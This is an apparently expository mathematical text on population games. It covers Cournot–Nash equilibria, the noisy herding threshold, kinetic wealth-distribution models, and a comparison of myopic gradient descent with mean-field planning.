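In an example with no potential, agents' homes θ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An agent who chooses location x has cost ½(x − θ)² plus the average of ½a(x − y²)² over the other agents' locations y. The best reply is x = (θ + aq)/(1 + a), where q is the average of y². Blanchet and Carlier's condition guarantees convergence when a is below ½, but it is far from necessary. With a = 1, if everyone starts at home and repeatedly plays the best reply, q goes from 0.333 to 0.194, 0.141 and 0.124, and settles at 0.116. The agents end up evenly spread between about 0.06 and 0.56.

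Local congestion doesn't fit this scheme because small movements can change the slope of the congestion cost by any amount. For games with both congestion and non-symmetric interaction, Blanchet and Carlier combine minimisation with a fixed-point argument to prove that an equilibrium exists. They also show that strict Lasry–Lions monotonicity makes the equilibrium distribution of locations unique, whether or not the game has a potential. *Dynamic Cournot-Nash Equilibrium* (2022) proves similar existence and uniqueness results for a dynamic version of the model. None of these results shows that gradient dynamics converges.

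### From N players to a continuum

A continuum of players approximates a large finite population, so its equilibria should resemble those of large finite games. Blanchet and Carlier proved that limits of Nash equilibria of N-player games are Cournot–Nash equilibria if the players' costs are continuous, uniformly in N, in types, actions and the distribution of the other players' actions. For mixed strategies, they need the stronger condition that costs change at most in proportion to changes in these variables.

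Machado and colleagues weaken these assumptions for symmetric pairwise interactions. They draw the types of N players independently from p, and player i pays

c(θᵢ,xᵢ) + v(xᵢ) + (1/N) Σ φ(xᵢ,xⱼ),

with the sum over all other players j. This finite game has a potential J_N. They prove that J_N converges to J in a sense called Γ-convergence, which has two parts. Along any converging sequence of populations, the limit of J_N must not be below J. And for every population, some sequence converging to it must have values of J_N whose limit is no higher than J. Together these conditions ensure that if minimisers of J_N converge, their limit minimises J.

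That alone would cover only equilibria that minimise the potential, and players acting separately have no particular reason to find those. But Machado and colleagues show that if φ is continuous and bounded, the limit of every convergent sequence of Nash equilibria is a Cournot–Nash equilibrium. The result holds whether players choose before or after they learn one another's types.

An example in the paper suggests that some condition on φ is necessary. There are two places, 0 and 1. Two agents at 0 don't affect each other, two agents at different places each gain 1, and two agents at 1 each incur an infinite cost. With N agents, having one at 1 and the rest at 0 is an equilibrium. As N grows, the fraction at 1 tends to zero, so in the limit everyone is at 0. That state minimises the potential, but it isn't an equilibrium of the continuum game, because anyone could gain by moving to 1. If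 two agents at 1 instead each incur a cost of 98, the problem disappears, and the continuum equilibrium has 1 per cent of agents at 1.

The theorem does not directly cover the commuters' game, because the congestion cost there depends on the density at a point and not on pairs of agents. If we measure crowding over a small window with smooth edges, the cost becomes an average over pairs, and the theorem applies for any fixed window width. Letting the window shrink as N grows requires a separate argument.

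## Herding with random error: several equilibria and a threshold

Random errors spread a population out, just as a congestion cost of σ ln m would. When agents also want to agree with one another, herding opposes this spreading, and the number of equilibria depends on which effect is stronger.

Degond and colleagues study this with agents who choose a direction of travel, such as pedestrians or fish. An action x is a unit vector in n dimensions, so the set of actions is a circle for n = 2 and an ordinary sphere for n = 3. Let J = ∫ y m(y) dy be the average of everyone's directions, and call its length r the alignment. The alignment is 1 if everyone faces the same way and 0 if the directions cancel out. The cost is

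Φ(x,m) = −x·J,

which is −r for an agent who faces the average direction and r for one who faces the opposite way.

Up to a constant, this cost is the average of ½|x − y|² over everyone else, so agents want to be close together, as in the guessing game with k = 1. On a line, noise widens the crowd but never breaks it up, whereas on a sphere it can carry agents all the way round. Agents who face opposite ways then cancel in the average, which shortens J and gives everyone less reason to turn towards it.

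On the circle, write θ for an agent's angle and ψ for the angle of J. Then

dθ = −r sin(θ − ψ) dt + √(2σ) dW,

which physicists call the noisy Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators. From here on, m is the density relative to a uniform one, so the uniform density is m = 1.

### Equilibria of the effective cost

As in any game with noise on a compact, connected set of actions, the stationary densities here are the solutions of the fixed-point equation m = exp(−Φ(x,m)/σ)/Z. Taking logarithms gives Φ + σ ln m = −σ ln Z. The left side is the effective cost of an action, and the right side is the same for every action, so the density is a Nash equilibrium of the effective cost.

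Degond and colleagues often call these densities "Nash equilibria", but in general they are not equilibria of the game the agents are actually playing. In the herding game without noise, if J is not zero, cost is lowest in the direction of J, so at a Nash equilibrium every agent faces exactly that way. If J is zero, every direction has zero cost, so any such density is an equilibrium. With noise, an aligned stationary density is proportional to exp(x·J/σ), which puts some agents in every direction, and almost all of them could lower their true cost by turning. The uniform density, however, is an equilibrium of both games.

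### Errors that depend on their cost

Economists derived the same fixed points in another way. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004) consider a finite number of players, each with their own density of decisions. Players move towards higher expected payoffs at a speed proportional to the slope of the expected payoff, with normally distributed errors. The stationary densities are logit equilibria. In a logit equilibrium, each player chooses an action with density proportional to exp(−cost/σ), where the costs are those that result when everybody chooses this way. Logit equilibrium is a continuous version of the quantal response equilibrium that McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995.

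The random shocks are equally strong everywhere, but descent quickly undoes an error where the cost is steep and lets it persist where the cost is flat. Agents therefore err more when errors add little to their cost. Multiplying all costs by ten changes the stationary densities in the same way as dividing σ by ten, and adding a constant to all costs does not change them.

Anderson and colleagues cite some evidence that stakes matter in this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Players rejected low offers less often when the sum was $400 than when it was $20. However, logit equilibrium with a fixed σ tends to predict a stronger response to stakes than people show in the laboratory.

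Logit equilibrium also rules out states like the uneven splits in the repulsion game, where most agents used the higher-cost end of the interval. At a logit equilibrium, a lower-cost action always has a higher density than a higher-cost one, however far apart the two are. But some logit equilibria are unstable, including one in the herding game.

### Deriving the threshold

An agent at x moves with the part of J that is tangent to the sphere, J − (x·J)x. Noise shortens the average direction at rate (n − 1)σ, because random steps along a sphere gradually make an agent forget where it was facing. Averaging over the population gives

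dJ/dt = [1 − (n − 1)σ] J − ∫ x(x·J) m dx.

For a uniform population, the last integral is J/n, because the squares of the n coordinates of x have equal averages that add up to one. Close to the uniform density, therefore,

dJ/dt ≈ (n − 1)(1/n − σ) J.

A slight alignment grows if σ is below 1/n and dies out if σ is above it. The threshold is ½ on the circle and ⅓ on the ordinary sphere. It is lower in higher dimensions because there are more directions in which agents can deviate.

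To find the aligned equilibria, write Ω for the direction of J and κ for r/σ. The fixed-point equation then says that m is proportional to exp(κ x·Ω). Statisticians call this the von Mises–Fisher density. It resembles a bell curve wrapped around the sphere, and κ measures its concentration. Let c(κ) be its alignment. This must equal the alignment r = σκ that produced the density, so

c(κ) = σκ.

One solution is κ = 0, the uniform density. Any other must satisfy c(κ)/κ = σ. Frouvelle and Liu (2011), in *Dynamics in a kinetic model of oriented particles with phase transition*, prove that this ratio falls strictly from 1/n to 0 as κ goes from 0 to infinity. Its derivative is

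(1/κ) [1 − c(κ)² − n c(κ)/κ],

and they show that the bracket is negative by expanding it in powers of κ and pairing terms until every coefficient is minus a sum of squares with positive weights. So when σ is at or above 1/n, the uniform density is the only equilibrium. When σ is below 1/n, there is exactly one positive κ, and since Ω is arbitrary, there is one aligned equilibrium for each direction.

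The alignment is close to √((n + 2)(1/n − σ)) just below the threshold, so it rises steeply from zero as σ falls. On the circle, reducing σ from 0.50 to 0.49 raises it to about 0.2.

Other kinds of agreement can produce a jump. Suppose agents only want to share an axis and can face either way along it, like rod-shaped molecules with a pairwise cost of −(x·y)². *A note on phase transitions for the Smoluchowski equation with dipolar potential* (2012) points out that the three-dimensional version shows hysteresis. Over a range of noise levels, the uniform and aligned states are both stable, and the population's past determines which one it is in.

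The herding threshold exists because agents are pulled only weakly towards a weak consensus. In an earlier model by Degond and Motsch, agents turn towards the average direction with a fixed strength ν, however short J is. The concentration is then always ν/σ, so an aligned equilibrium exists at every noise level. If the influences of nearby agents are summed instead of averaged, the pull also grows with the number ρ of neighbours. The threshold becomes σ = ρ/n, so a crowd aligns only where it is dense enough.

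The threshold is the same if agents, instead of moving gradually, revise at unit rate and choose by the logit rule. The alignment then obeys dr/dt = c(r/σ) − r, and a small alignment grows exactly when σ is below 1/n. This version also makes sense for n = 1, where the only actions are 1 and −1. In that case c(κ) = tanh κ, and the equilibrium condition is the mean-field equation of the Ising model of magnetism.

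### A numerical example

On the circle with σ = 0.25, half the threshold, solving c(κ) = 0.25κ numerically gives a concentration of 3.33 and an alignment of 0.83. The density in the common direction is about 770 times the density in the opposite one, and fewer than 2 per cent of agents face more than 90 degrees away from the common direction.

An agent who faces exactly in the common direction has a true cost of −0.83, while the average cost is −r² = −0.69. The average agent could therefore lower its cost by 0.14 by turning that way.

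The free energy of the herding game is

F(m) = σ ∫ m ln m dx − ½r².

F is zero for the uniform density. At the aligned equilibria, the noise term is 0.228 and the interaction term is −0.346, so F = −0.118. Frouvelle and Liu prove that the aligned densities are the only global minima of F whenever σ is below 1/n.

Below the threshold, the uniform density is a saddle. Adding a small lean, so that m = 1 + εx·Ω, changes F by about ε²(σ − 1/n)/(2n), which is negative. A disturbance that keeps the directions balanced raises F, because it increases the noise term and leaves r at zero. The uniform density is therefore unstable, but it is still a Nash equilibrium of the effective cost, because a Nash equilibrium only requires F to be flat to first order.

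### What the population pays

Degond and colleagues define the social cost as the average effective cost,

C(m) = σ ∫ m ln m dx − r².

As in the commuters' game, the interaction term has its full weight here but only half that weight in the free energy. An agent who turns changes its own cost and its partner's by the same amount, but responds only to the change in its own cost.

Gradient dynamics therefore minimises F rather than the population's cost C. Minimising C is the same as minimising F with the interaction doubled, so the condition becomes c(κ) = σκ/2. In the example, the best alignment for the population is 0.93, which is higher than the alignment it reaches at equilibrium.

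| Density (circle, σ = 0.25) | Alignment | Free energy | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned equilibrium | 0.83 | −0.118 | −0.463 |
| Lowest social cost | 0.93 | −0.086 | −0.519 |

If agents start at the density with the lowest social cost and each follow their own effective cost downhill, the free energy falls but the social cost rises from −0.519 to −0.463.

A tax can correct this by charging each agent for the cost it imposes on others. Here that cost is −x·J, the same as the agent's own interaction cost, because the pairwise cost is symmetric. The tax changes the effective cost to

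−2x·J + σ ln m,

and the potential of the new game is the social cost C. For most agents the tax is really a subsidy, since it is negative for anyone within 90 degrees of the average direction. The authorities pay out r² per agent on average, which they can recover through a flat charge that leaves incentives unchanged.

The tax also raises the threshold from 1/n to 2/n. On the circle with σ = 0.6, an untaxed population ends up with no common direction, although the social cost would be lower if agents were aligned. With the tax, the population reaches an alignment of 0.77.

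*Optimal transport and Cournot-Nash equilibria* designs a similar tax for the holiday game that corrects for congestion as well as interaction. A congestion cost f(m) requires a charge of m f'(m), because one more visitor raises the cost by f'(m) for each of the m people already there. For the commuters, whose delay equals the density, the charge is m(x).

Whether this is the right tax for the herding game depends on what the noise represents. Anderson and colleagues note that random errors can be interpreted either as mistakes or as differences in taste that an observer can't see, and that the formulas are the same. If the errors are differences in taste, C is a sensible measure of welfare, because σ ∫ m ln m measures what people lose by giving up their preferred directions to agree with others. If they are mistakes, only the true cost matters, which averages −r². A larger subsidy then always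 lowers the average cost, because it pushes the alignment closer to 1.

### How fast the population settles

Frouvelle and Liu prove that, above the threshold, every population approaches the uniform density, and its distance from that density decays at least as fast as exp(−(n − 1)(σ − 1/n)t). This rate can't be improved, because a slight alignment dies out at the same rate.

Their proof uses a measure of distance other than the free energy. On the circle, let z_k be the average of e^{ikθ} over the population, so that |z₁| = r. The equation for each z_k involves products of averages, but in the following sum these products cancel, apart from one term:

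½ d/dt Σ |z_k|²/k = −σ Σ k|z_k|² + ½|z₁|²,

where the sums run over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The right-hand side is at most (½ − σ) Σ |z_k|²/k, which gives exponential decay at rate σ − ½.

Below the threshold, the population converges exponentially to a single aligned equilibrium if J is initially nonzero. The initial density determines the final direction. Near the threshold, the rate is about 2(n − 1)(1/n − σ). Further from the threshold, Frouvelle and Liu's explicit bound contains a factor e^(−2κ), which they describe as rough. In the example, the bound guarantees a rate of 0.00025, but linearising the equations around the aligned equilibrium gives about 0.57.

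If J is exactly zero at the start, it stays zero. No agent has a reason to turn, so the agents diffuse towards the uniform density, even below the threshold. A finite population would not stay balanced. With 10,000 agents, chance produces an alignment of around 0.01. When σ = 0.25, this alignment grows at a rate of about 0.25 while it is small. At that rate, it would increase a hundredfold in roughly 18 units of time, so a common direction emerges fairly quickly.

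Exactly at the threshold, convergence is no longer exponential. On the circle, the exact equation for the alignment is

dr/dt = (½ − σ)r − ½r z₂,

if we measure angles from the average direction and the population is symmetric about it. With σ = ½ the first term vanishes, and z₂ soon settles near r²/2. This leaves dr/dt ≈ −r³/4, so r decays like √(2/t). The alignment is about 0.1 at t = 200 and doesn't fall to 0.01 until t = 20,000. At σ = 0.6, the same tenfold reduction takes about 23 units of time.

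Choi, Jeong and Seo (2025), in *Wasserstein-Łojasiewicz inequalities and asymptotics of McKean-Vlasov equation*, relate such rates to the shape of the free energy near its resting states. Let D be the dissipation, the population average of the squared slope of the effective cost, and F* the free energy at the limit. They prove that near any stationary density

√D ≥ A |F − F*|^p

for some positive constant A and some p from ½ up to, but not including, 1. If p = ½, convergence is exponential. For larger p, the Wasserstein distance to the limit shrinks at least as fast as t^(−(1−p)/(2p−1)). At the herding threshold on the circle, the free energy is about r⁴/8 and D is about r⁶/8, so p = ¾, which gives the same 1/√t decay.

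Their theorem covers many other noisy games on a circle, or on a torus in higher dimensions. The private and pairwise costs must be analytic, meaning that a power series represents them near each point, except that the pairwise cost may have a limited singularity where two agents' actions coincide. The pairwise cost must also depend symmetrically on the difference between the two actions. Then every population whose density stays bounded converges to a single stationary density, even if the game has many. The theorem doesn't determine which one, and the limit need not be a global minimum of the free energy.

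### Herds of finite size

All the aligned equilibria have the same free energy, so nothing keeps a finite herd facing in one direction. *Metastability and Sharp Propagation-of-Chaos Thresholds …* (Banerjee, 2026) reviews work by Bertini, Giacomin and Poquet, who found that a herd of N agents soon aligns and that its common direction then wanders like a Brownian motion over times of order N. In the continuum equation, the direction stays fixed. Small groups in the guessing game with k = 1 drift between conventions for the same reason that finite herds change direction.

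The alignment itself lasts much longer. Banerjee proves that if the free energy has only one global minimum up to rotation, then for populations that start in that minimum's basin of attraction, the continuum equation stays accurate up to rotation at all times. The herding game on the circle meets this condition.

Other pairwise costs on the circle can give the free energy several local minima with different values. According to the continuum equation, a population that starts near a non-global minimum can stay there forever, but in a finite population of N agents, chance eventually moves the population away. Banerjee shows that, under some conditions on the landscape, the equation stays accurate until a time of about e^(ND) and then fails, where D depends on the free-energy barriers around the minimum. If D is 0.01, e^(ND) is about 2.7 for 100 agents and about 22,000 for 1,000.

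## Trading and wealth: fast decisions inside a slowly changing economy

In the games so far, an agent's action is the only thing about it that changes. Degond, Liu and Ringhofer (2013), in *Evolution of the distribution of wealth in an economic environment*, study agents with two changing attributes. An agent's wealth x changes quickly through trade. Its economic position z, which could be its region, social status or level of education, changes slowly. Position affects wealth because agents trade mostly with others in similar positions, and wealth affects position because money pays for training or a move. Each agent obeys

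dz/dt = w(z,x),

dx = −(∂Φ/∂x) dt + √(2σ) x dW.

The function w gives the speed at which an agent at z with wealth x changes position. The second line is gradient dynamics with noise, where Φ is a trading cost. The noise is now proportional to x, because people with more money invested have more to gain or lose. The trading cost averages φ(x − y) over nearby agents with wealth y. Because φ is even, one partner's gain is the other's loss, so trade leaves total wealth unchanged.

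### The closure

Let f(z,x,t) be the joint density of positions and wealth. For a large population,

∂f/∂t + ∂(wf)/∂z = Q(f), where Q(f) = ∂/∂x (f ∂Φ/∂x) + σ ∂²(x²f)/∂x².

The left side describes movement between positions, and Q describes everything that happens to wealth. The aim is an equation for positions alone.

Let ε be the time wealth takes to settle divided by the time positions take to change. Measure both time and position in units 1/ε times larger. Each derivative on the left then gains a factor ε, while w stays the same because it is a distance divided by a time:

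ε [∂f/∂t + ∂(wf)/∂z] = Q(f).

In these units, agents trade only within a distance of order ε. The trading cost therefore depends only on the wealth of agents at the same position, up to an error of order ε². (Degond and colleagues assume that agents trade as often as before, however small this neighbourhood is.)

As ε goes to zero, the left side vanishes, leaving Q(f) = 0. At each position, wealth has settled into a stationary density m, which solves a fixed-point equation like the one for herding. So f = ρ(z,t) m(x), where ρ is the density of agents at z, and m can also vary with z and t.

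To find how ρ changes, go back to positive ε and integrate over x. Trade and luck don't create or remove agents, so Q integrates to zero and the factor ε cancels:

∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂z = 0, where u = ∫ w(z,x) m(x) dx.

For positive ε, this equation is exact if m is the actual density of wealth at z. In the limit, replacing this density with the equilibrium density closes the equation.

Multiplying by x before integrating gives a similar equation for wealth. Q drops out again, because trade conserves wealth and lucky and unlucky investments cancel on average. If M is the mean wealth at z, then

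∂(ρM)/∂t + ∂(ρE)/∂z = 0, where E = ∫ x w(z,x) m(x) dx.

A function whose integral against Q is always zero, such as 1 or x, is called a collision invariant. The name comes from the theory of gases, where molecular collisions conserve mass, momentum and energy.

### The distribution of wealth

The simplest trading cost is the average of ½γ(x − y)² over y, whose slope in x is γ(x − M). Wealth then moves towards the local mean M at rate γ, as guesses do in the guessing game with k = 1.

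Bouchaud and Mézard, in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy* (2000), had obtained the same equation without a game. In their model, everyone spends a fraction γ of their wealth per year on what others produce and earns an equal share of what others spend. This explanation is easier to accept than the game, in which a rich agent lowers its cost by losing money. Degond and colleagues answer that agents are not trying to share their wealth, but receive goods and services in return, which the game leaves out.

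In equilibrium, no net flow of agents crosses any level of wealth, so

γ(x − M) m + σ d(x²m)/dx = 0.

Solving for x²m and dividing by x² gives

m(x) = C x^(−2−γ/σ) exp(−γM/(σx)),

where C makes the total one. This is an inverse gamma distribution, meaning that 1/x has a gamma distribution. Its mean is M whatever M is, so there is one equilibrium for each level of mean wealth.

For large x, the fraction of agents richer than x falls like x^(−α), with

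α = 1 + γ/σ.

This follows from how the logarithm of a very rich agent's wealth changes. Trade lowers it at rate γ. The noise makes it fluctuate with strength σ and, by Itô's formula, lowers it at a further rate σ. A random walk with this downward drift has a stationary density proportional to exp(−α ln x), which is a power of x. Noise of constant size would give a bell curve instead. The tail gets thinner with more trade and fatter with more investment noise.

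Bouchaud and Mézard suggest values of about 0.01 per year for both γ and σ, which give α = 2. The richest 1 per cent then own about 14 per cent of all wealth. By their formula, an annual wealth tax of 1 per cent, with the revenue shared equally, has the same effect on α as raising γ by 0.01. It increases α to 3 and cuts the share of the richest 1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

As in the other noisy games, the stationary density is a Nash equilibrium of an effective cost and not of the trading cost itself. Because the noise is proportional to wealth, the effective cost is now

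(γ + 2σ) ln x + γM/x + σ ln m(x).

Degond and colleagues could not find a potential for the model with noise. In the quadratic case there is none, because an extra agent at y adds γy/x to the cost at x, and this term is not symmetric in x and y. At a single position, though, trade keeps M fixed, and treating M as a constant gives a free energy that falls over time.

### Agents and wealth on the move

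With quadratic trading, M determines m, so the equations for ρ and ρM form a closed system once w is known. Suppose each agent's social status rises at a speed equal to their wealth, w = x. Then u = M, and E is the mean square of wealth, M²γ/(γ − σ). If γ = 2σ, the wealth at each status level moves up at an average speed of 2M, twice the average speed of the people there, because richer people rise faster. Small disturbances travel towards higher status at two speeds, about 0.59M and 3.41M, much as sound in a moving gas travels at different speeds with and against the flow.

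If γ ≤ σ, the mean square of wealth is infinite and the wealth equation in this example breaks down. Bouchaud and Mézard suggest values for which γ = σ.

Degond and colleagues also prove that, if trade is strong enough relative to noise, Q conserves only the number of agents and the amount of wealth. A third conserved quantity would give three equations for two unknowns.

### When total wealth can change

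To allow for productivity and inflation, Degond, Liu and Ringhofer (2014), in *Evolution of wealth in a nonconservative economy driven by local Nash equilibria*, drop the assumption that total wealth is fixed. Agents now trade with the market as a whole, and their velocity depends on its mean M and variance V:

v = −σ(1 + M²/V) x + σ(1 + 1/R) M.

The trading rate, the absolute value of the coefficient of x, is high when V is small compared with M², so agents trade more in a predictable market. R is the level of risk they accept, expressed as a ratio of variance to squared mean.

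Averaging the velocity gives

dM/dt = σM (1/R − M²/V).

Mean wealth M grows when V/M² is above R and shrinks when V/M² is below R. The same calculation for the mean square V shows that V stays constant, so M moves to √(V/R). With R = ¼, a market that starts with M = 1 and V = 1 ends with a mean wealth of 2.

The stationary density is again an inverse gamma distribution, now with α = 2 + 1/R. The exponent depends only on the risk that agents accept, and σ affects only how fast the market settles.

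The closure needs a new step, because multiplying by x no longer removes Q and leaves a term of order 1/ε. Degond and colleagues multiply by x²/2 − Mx instead, with M the current mean. They call this a generalised collision invariant, because the function itself depends on the state of the population. Its integral against Q is half the rate at which trade and noise change the variance, which is zero. If Uₖ is the average of xᵏw in equilibrium, the second slow equation is

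½(1 + R) ∂(ρM²)/∂t − M ∂(ρM)/∂t + ½ ∂(ρU₂)/∂z − M ∂(ρU₁)/∂z = 0.

Strangely, merging groups of unequal wealth makes people richer on average, even though nothing in the model represents the production that would create the extra wealth. For example, when R = 1, two equally large groups with mean wealth 1 and 3 have variances of 1 and 9. If they come together at one position, the merged group starts with a mean of 2 and a variance of 6. The mean would stay at 2 in the conservative model, but here it rises to √6, or about 2.45. Growth stops once V/M² reaches R, so a single market cannot keep growing.

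### Where the derivation can fail

The derivation is formal. Degond and colleagues assume without proof that f and all its derivatives converge as ε goes to zero, and then work out which equations the limit must satisfy.

For trading costs that aren't quadratic, the equations may not close, because several stationary densities could have the same mean, and then ρ and M do not determine u. Degond and colleagues leave open how many there are and which are stable. If the equilibria are separate, neighbouring positions could settle into different ones, and f would jump between them instead of converging smoothly.

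The herding game provides a concrete case. Let the fast action be the direction in which a pedestrian walks and the slow variable the place where they are. As Degond and colleagues show, the closure then gives

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρrΩ) = 0,

where r is the local alignment and Ω the common direction. But every Ω is an equilibrium, so this equation alone cannot determine where the crowd goes. They obtain a second equation, for Ω, from a generalised collision invariant. Where the crowd is too thin to align, u is zero and ρ doesn't change at all on this time scale. One has to watch for much longer to see the pedestrians spread out by diffusion.

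Wealth models also need large populations at each position. Liu and Serota (2017), in *On absence of steady state in the Bouchaud-Mézard network model*, point out that M is not constant with finitely many agents, because the random gains and losses of the richest do not average out. The wealth distribution keeps its shape and exponent, but its scale drifts with M. Their formula gives M a standard deviation of about 16 per cent after 1,000 units of time for 8,192 agents with γ = 0.1 and σ = 0.05.

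Trading with only a few partners also changes the exponent. When Bouchaud and Mézard simulated agents with four partners on average, α fell below 1 for γ/σ less than about 0.3. A few agents then own a sizeable share of all wealth, however large the population. This cannot happen when everyone trades with everyone, because α is then always above 1.

### Comparison with data

Neither wealth paper by Degond, Liu and Ringhofer fits its model to data. Both cite a review as evidence that real wealth has a power-law tail, and the 2014 paper leaves its risk parameter to be matched to market data. A power-law tail is weak evidence for the game, because the same equation also follows from simple spending rules.

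The size of the tail is harder to match. Bouchaud and Mézard write that it is common for 5 per cent of people to own 90 per cent of the wealth. With α = 2, the richest 5 per cent own only 30 per cent. Raising their share to 90 per cent requires an α of about 1.05, with γ around a twentieth of σ.

The separation of time scales is also doubtful. Degond and colleagues justify it by observing that people trade far more often than they migrate or change their social status. But frequent trades don't make the wealth distribution settle quickly if each one moves little wealth. The relaxation time depends on γ and σ, and Bouchaud and Mézard estimate it at about 100 years for values of 0.01 per year. People change region or finish an education much sooner than that, so ε would be larger than 1 for these applications.

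Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, fitted the quadratic model, with a common growth rate added, to the wealth shares of the richest Americans from 1917 to 2012. They set the noise from share-price volatility and chose γ each year to reproduce the observed shares. Even at its peak of about 0.02 per year, the ten-year average of γ implied that wealth would take about 50 years to settle. That average has been negative since the mid-1980s, meaning that wealth flows on balance from poorer people to richer ones. When γ is negative, no stationary distribution exists, so the closure has no local equilibrium to use.

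A negative γ could, however, result from the model's assumption that all agents have the same expected return on their investments. If the rich in fact earn higher returns, the difference would appear in the fit as a transfer from the poor to the rich.

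## Myopic descent compared with planning ahead

Agents who follow the gradient respond only to their current cost landscape, even when it is about to change. In a dynamic mean-field game, by contrast, each agent plans its whole path and correctly forecasts what the population will do. Lasry and Lions introduced these games in the 2000s, at the same time as Huang, Caines and Malhamé.

### A plan and a forecast

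Suppose an agent chooses its velocity u from time 0 to time T, so that dx = u dt + √(2σ) dW. It pays Φ(x,m) per unit of time for its action and ½α|u|² for its speed, and it minimises the expected value of

∫₀ᵀ [Φ(x,m(t)) + ½α|u|²] dt.

Take the future path of m as known for the moment, and let w(t,x) be the lowest expected cost from time t onwards for an agent at x. In a short time dt the agent pays (Φ + ½α|u|²)dt, moves, and then faces w at its new position. Expanding w with Itô's formula gives

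−∂w/∂t = Φ + σΔw + min over u of [½α|u|² + u·∇w].

The minimum is at u = −∇w/α, which leaves the value equation,

−∂w/∂t = Φ(x,m) − |∇w|²/(2α) + σΔw, with w(T,x) = 0.

Its known condition is at the end, when no costs remain, so one solves it backwards in time. If everyone plans in this way, the density obeys

∂m/∂t = ∇·(m∇w)/α + σΔm,

which one solves forwards from the initial density. Neither equation can be solved first, because w depends on the future of m, and m moves according to w. In a solution, the population does exactly what every agent forecast. Gradient dynamics has the same density equation with Φ in place of w, so planners also move downhill, but on a landscape of future costs.

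In the guessing game without noise, with α = 1 and cost ½(x − kM)², the best path satisfies x'' = x − kM, where primes denote time derivatives. Averaging over players gives M'' = (1 − k)M. For k = 2/3 and a long horizon, the mean decays at rate √(1/3), or about 0.58, compared with 0.33 under gradient dynamics. The decay is faster because planners aim at where they forecast the target will go.

Planners stop moving at T, because changing position then brings no benefit. This condition and the initial mean together determine the path. When k = 1.5 and T ≈ 2.22, no path satisfies both and no forecast can come true, unless the mean starts at exactly 0. With the same k and T = 3, the only consistent forecast takes the mean from 1 to −1.9, and each player crosses zero because all the others will.

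A planner therefore needs to know the cost of every action it might use, the strength of the noise, and the future path of the population, which depends on the other agents planning equally well. A gradient agent needs to know only its own action and the local slope of its cost.

In return, a planner can escape a poor local minimum. In the two-valley game with α = 1 and no noise, staying at 1 costs 9/4 more per unit of time than being at −2. The best route across the hill costs about 5.4 more in total than being at −2 from the start. Crossing therefore has a lower total cost than staying over any horizon longer than about 2.4, but a gradient agent stays at 1 forever.

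### From a short plan to steepest descent

Friedman and Ostrov justify following the gradient with a theorem from their 2010 paper, which shows that this is rational "in an appropriate sense" when adjustment costs are quadratic. Intuitively, an agent moving at velocity u lowers its cost at rate −u·∇Φ but incurs an adjustment cost of ½α|u|² per unit time. The net reduction is largest at u = −∇Φ/α. If the adjustment cost grew with the fourth power of speed, agents would still go downhill, but at a speed proportional to the cube root of the slope rather than to the slope itself.

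Degond, Herty and Liu (2014), in *Meanfield Games and Model Predictive Control*, connect the same rule to mean-field games. They use receding-horizon control, which engineers also call model predictive control: plan over a short window, act, and then plan again from the new position. Let an agent hold its velocity constant over a window of length Δt and treat everyone else as fixed. It minimises

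Φ(x + uΔt, m) + Δt·½α|u|².

To first order, the part that depends on u is Δt[u·∇Φ + ½α|u|²], so the best choice is again u = −∇Φ/α. As Δt goes to zero, agents follow dx/dt = −∇Φ/α, which is gradient dynamics when α = 1.

In this limit, the agent can treat the others as fixed without affecting its choice of velocity, because to first order their movements change its cost by the same amount whatever velocity it chooses.

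The factor Δt in front of the control penalty is a much stronger assumption. Over a real window, the agent would incur the cost Φ only for a time Δt, so its total cost would be about Δt[Φ(x + uΔt, m) + ½α|u|²]. The best velocity is then −Δt∇Φ/α, which vanishes as the window shrinks, because the agent would move only a little and benefit only briefly, making the move hardly worth any effort. Degond and colleagues scale the penalty by Δt to keep the velocity from vanishing, which is a mathematical reason, not a behavioural one. In effect, their agent counts its effort in full but values its new position as if it would stay there for one unit of time.

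They also derive the result from the two coupled equations. At the end of each window w is zero, and one step backwards makes it approximately Φ. Substituting Φ for w in the density equation gives gradient dynamics, and the value equation is no longer needed. Strictly, the backward step gives ΔtΦ rather than Φ. Barker (2019), in *From mean field games to the best reply strategy in a stochastic framework*, divides the running cost by Δt to remove the extra factor.

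Barker adds noise and a terminal cost g(x), which agents incur at time T. Barker spreads this cost evenly over the windows, so agents descend Φ + g/T. Noise doesn't change the velocity agents choose, because to first order its expected effect on cost is the same at every velocity. Shortening the window before or after letting the number of agents grow gives the same equation.

These derivations do not show that descent approximates the original game. Barker points out that, over the whole period, errors of order Δt in each window add up to an error of order one, and that the rescaling need not preserve the Nash equilibrium. Suppose an agent has ten units of time to approach a target, with α = 1, no running cost, no noise and a terminal cost of ½x². A planner moves at constant speed and ends at 1/11 of its initial distance. An agent who descends g/T ends at 37 per cent of that distance and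 has almost twice the planner's total cost, however short the windows are.

Agents who discount the future heavily also follow the gradient. *Comparing the Best Reply Strategy and Mean Field Games* (Barker, Degond and Wolfram, 2019) cites a derivation by Bertucci, Lasry and Lions in which the discount rate ρ goes to infinity. For large ρ, w is approximately Φ/ρ, so the agent follows the gradient at a speed proportional to 1/ρ. Here 1/ρ is roughly how far ahead the agent looks, and it plays the same role as the unit of time in the receding-horizon argument.

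### Tracking a target against noise

A single agent trying to stay near 0 shows what the shortcut costs. Let Φ = ½qx², and suppose the agent moves back towards 0 at velocity −gx, where g is its feedback. Noise and feedback balance at a variance of σ/g, so the long-run cost per unit of time is

½q(σ/g) + ½αg²(σ/g) = ½σ(q/g + αg).

This cost is lowest at g = √(q/α), where it equals σ√(qα). Substituting w = ½px² into the value equation gives the same feedback, with p² = qα and g = p/α. The gradient rule has g = q/α and a cost of ½σ(q + α). This exceeds the minimum by ½σ(√q − √α)², so the two costs are equal only when q = α.

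Agents with a rolling window of fixed length H and no rescaling fall in between. They act on the first moment of a plan that ends H later, and solving the value equation over the window gives a feedback of √(q/α) tanh(H√(q/α)). For α = 1 and q = 4, the results are:

| Rule | Feedback g | Cost of distance | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 2 | σ | σ | 2σ |
| Gradient | 4 | 0.5σ | 2σ | 2.5σ |
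| Rolling window, H = 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.31σ | 0.76σ | 2.07σ |
| Rolling window, H = 0.1 | 0.39 | 5.07σ | 0.20σ | 5.26σ |

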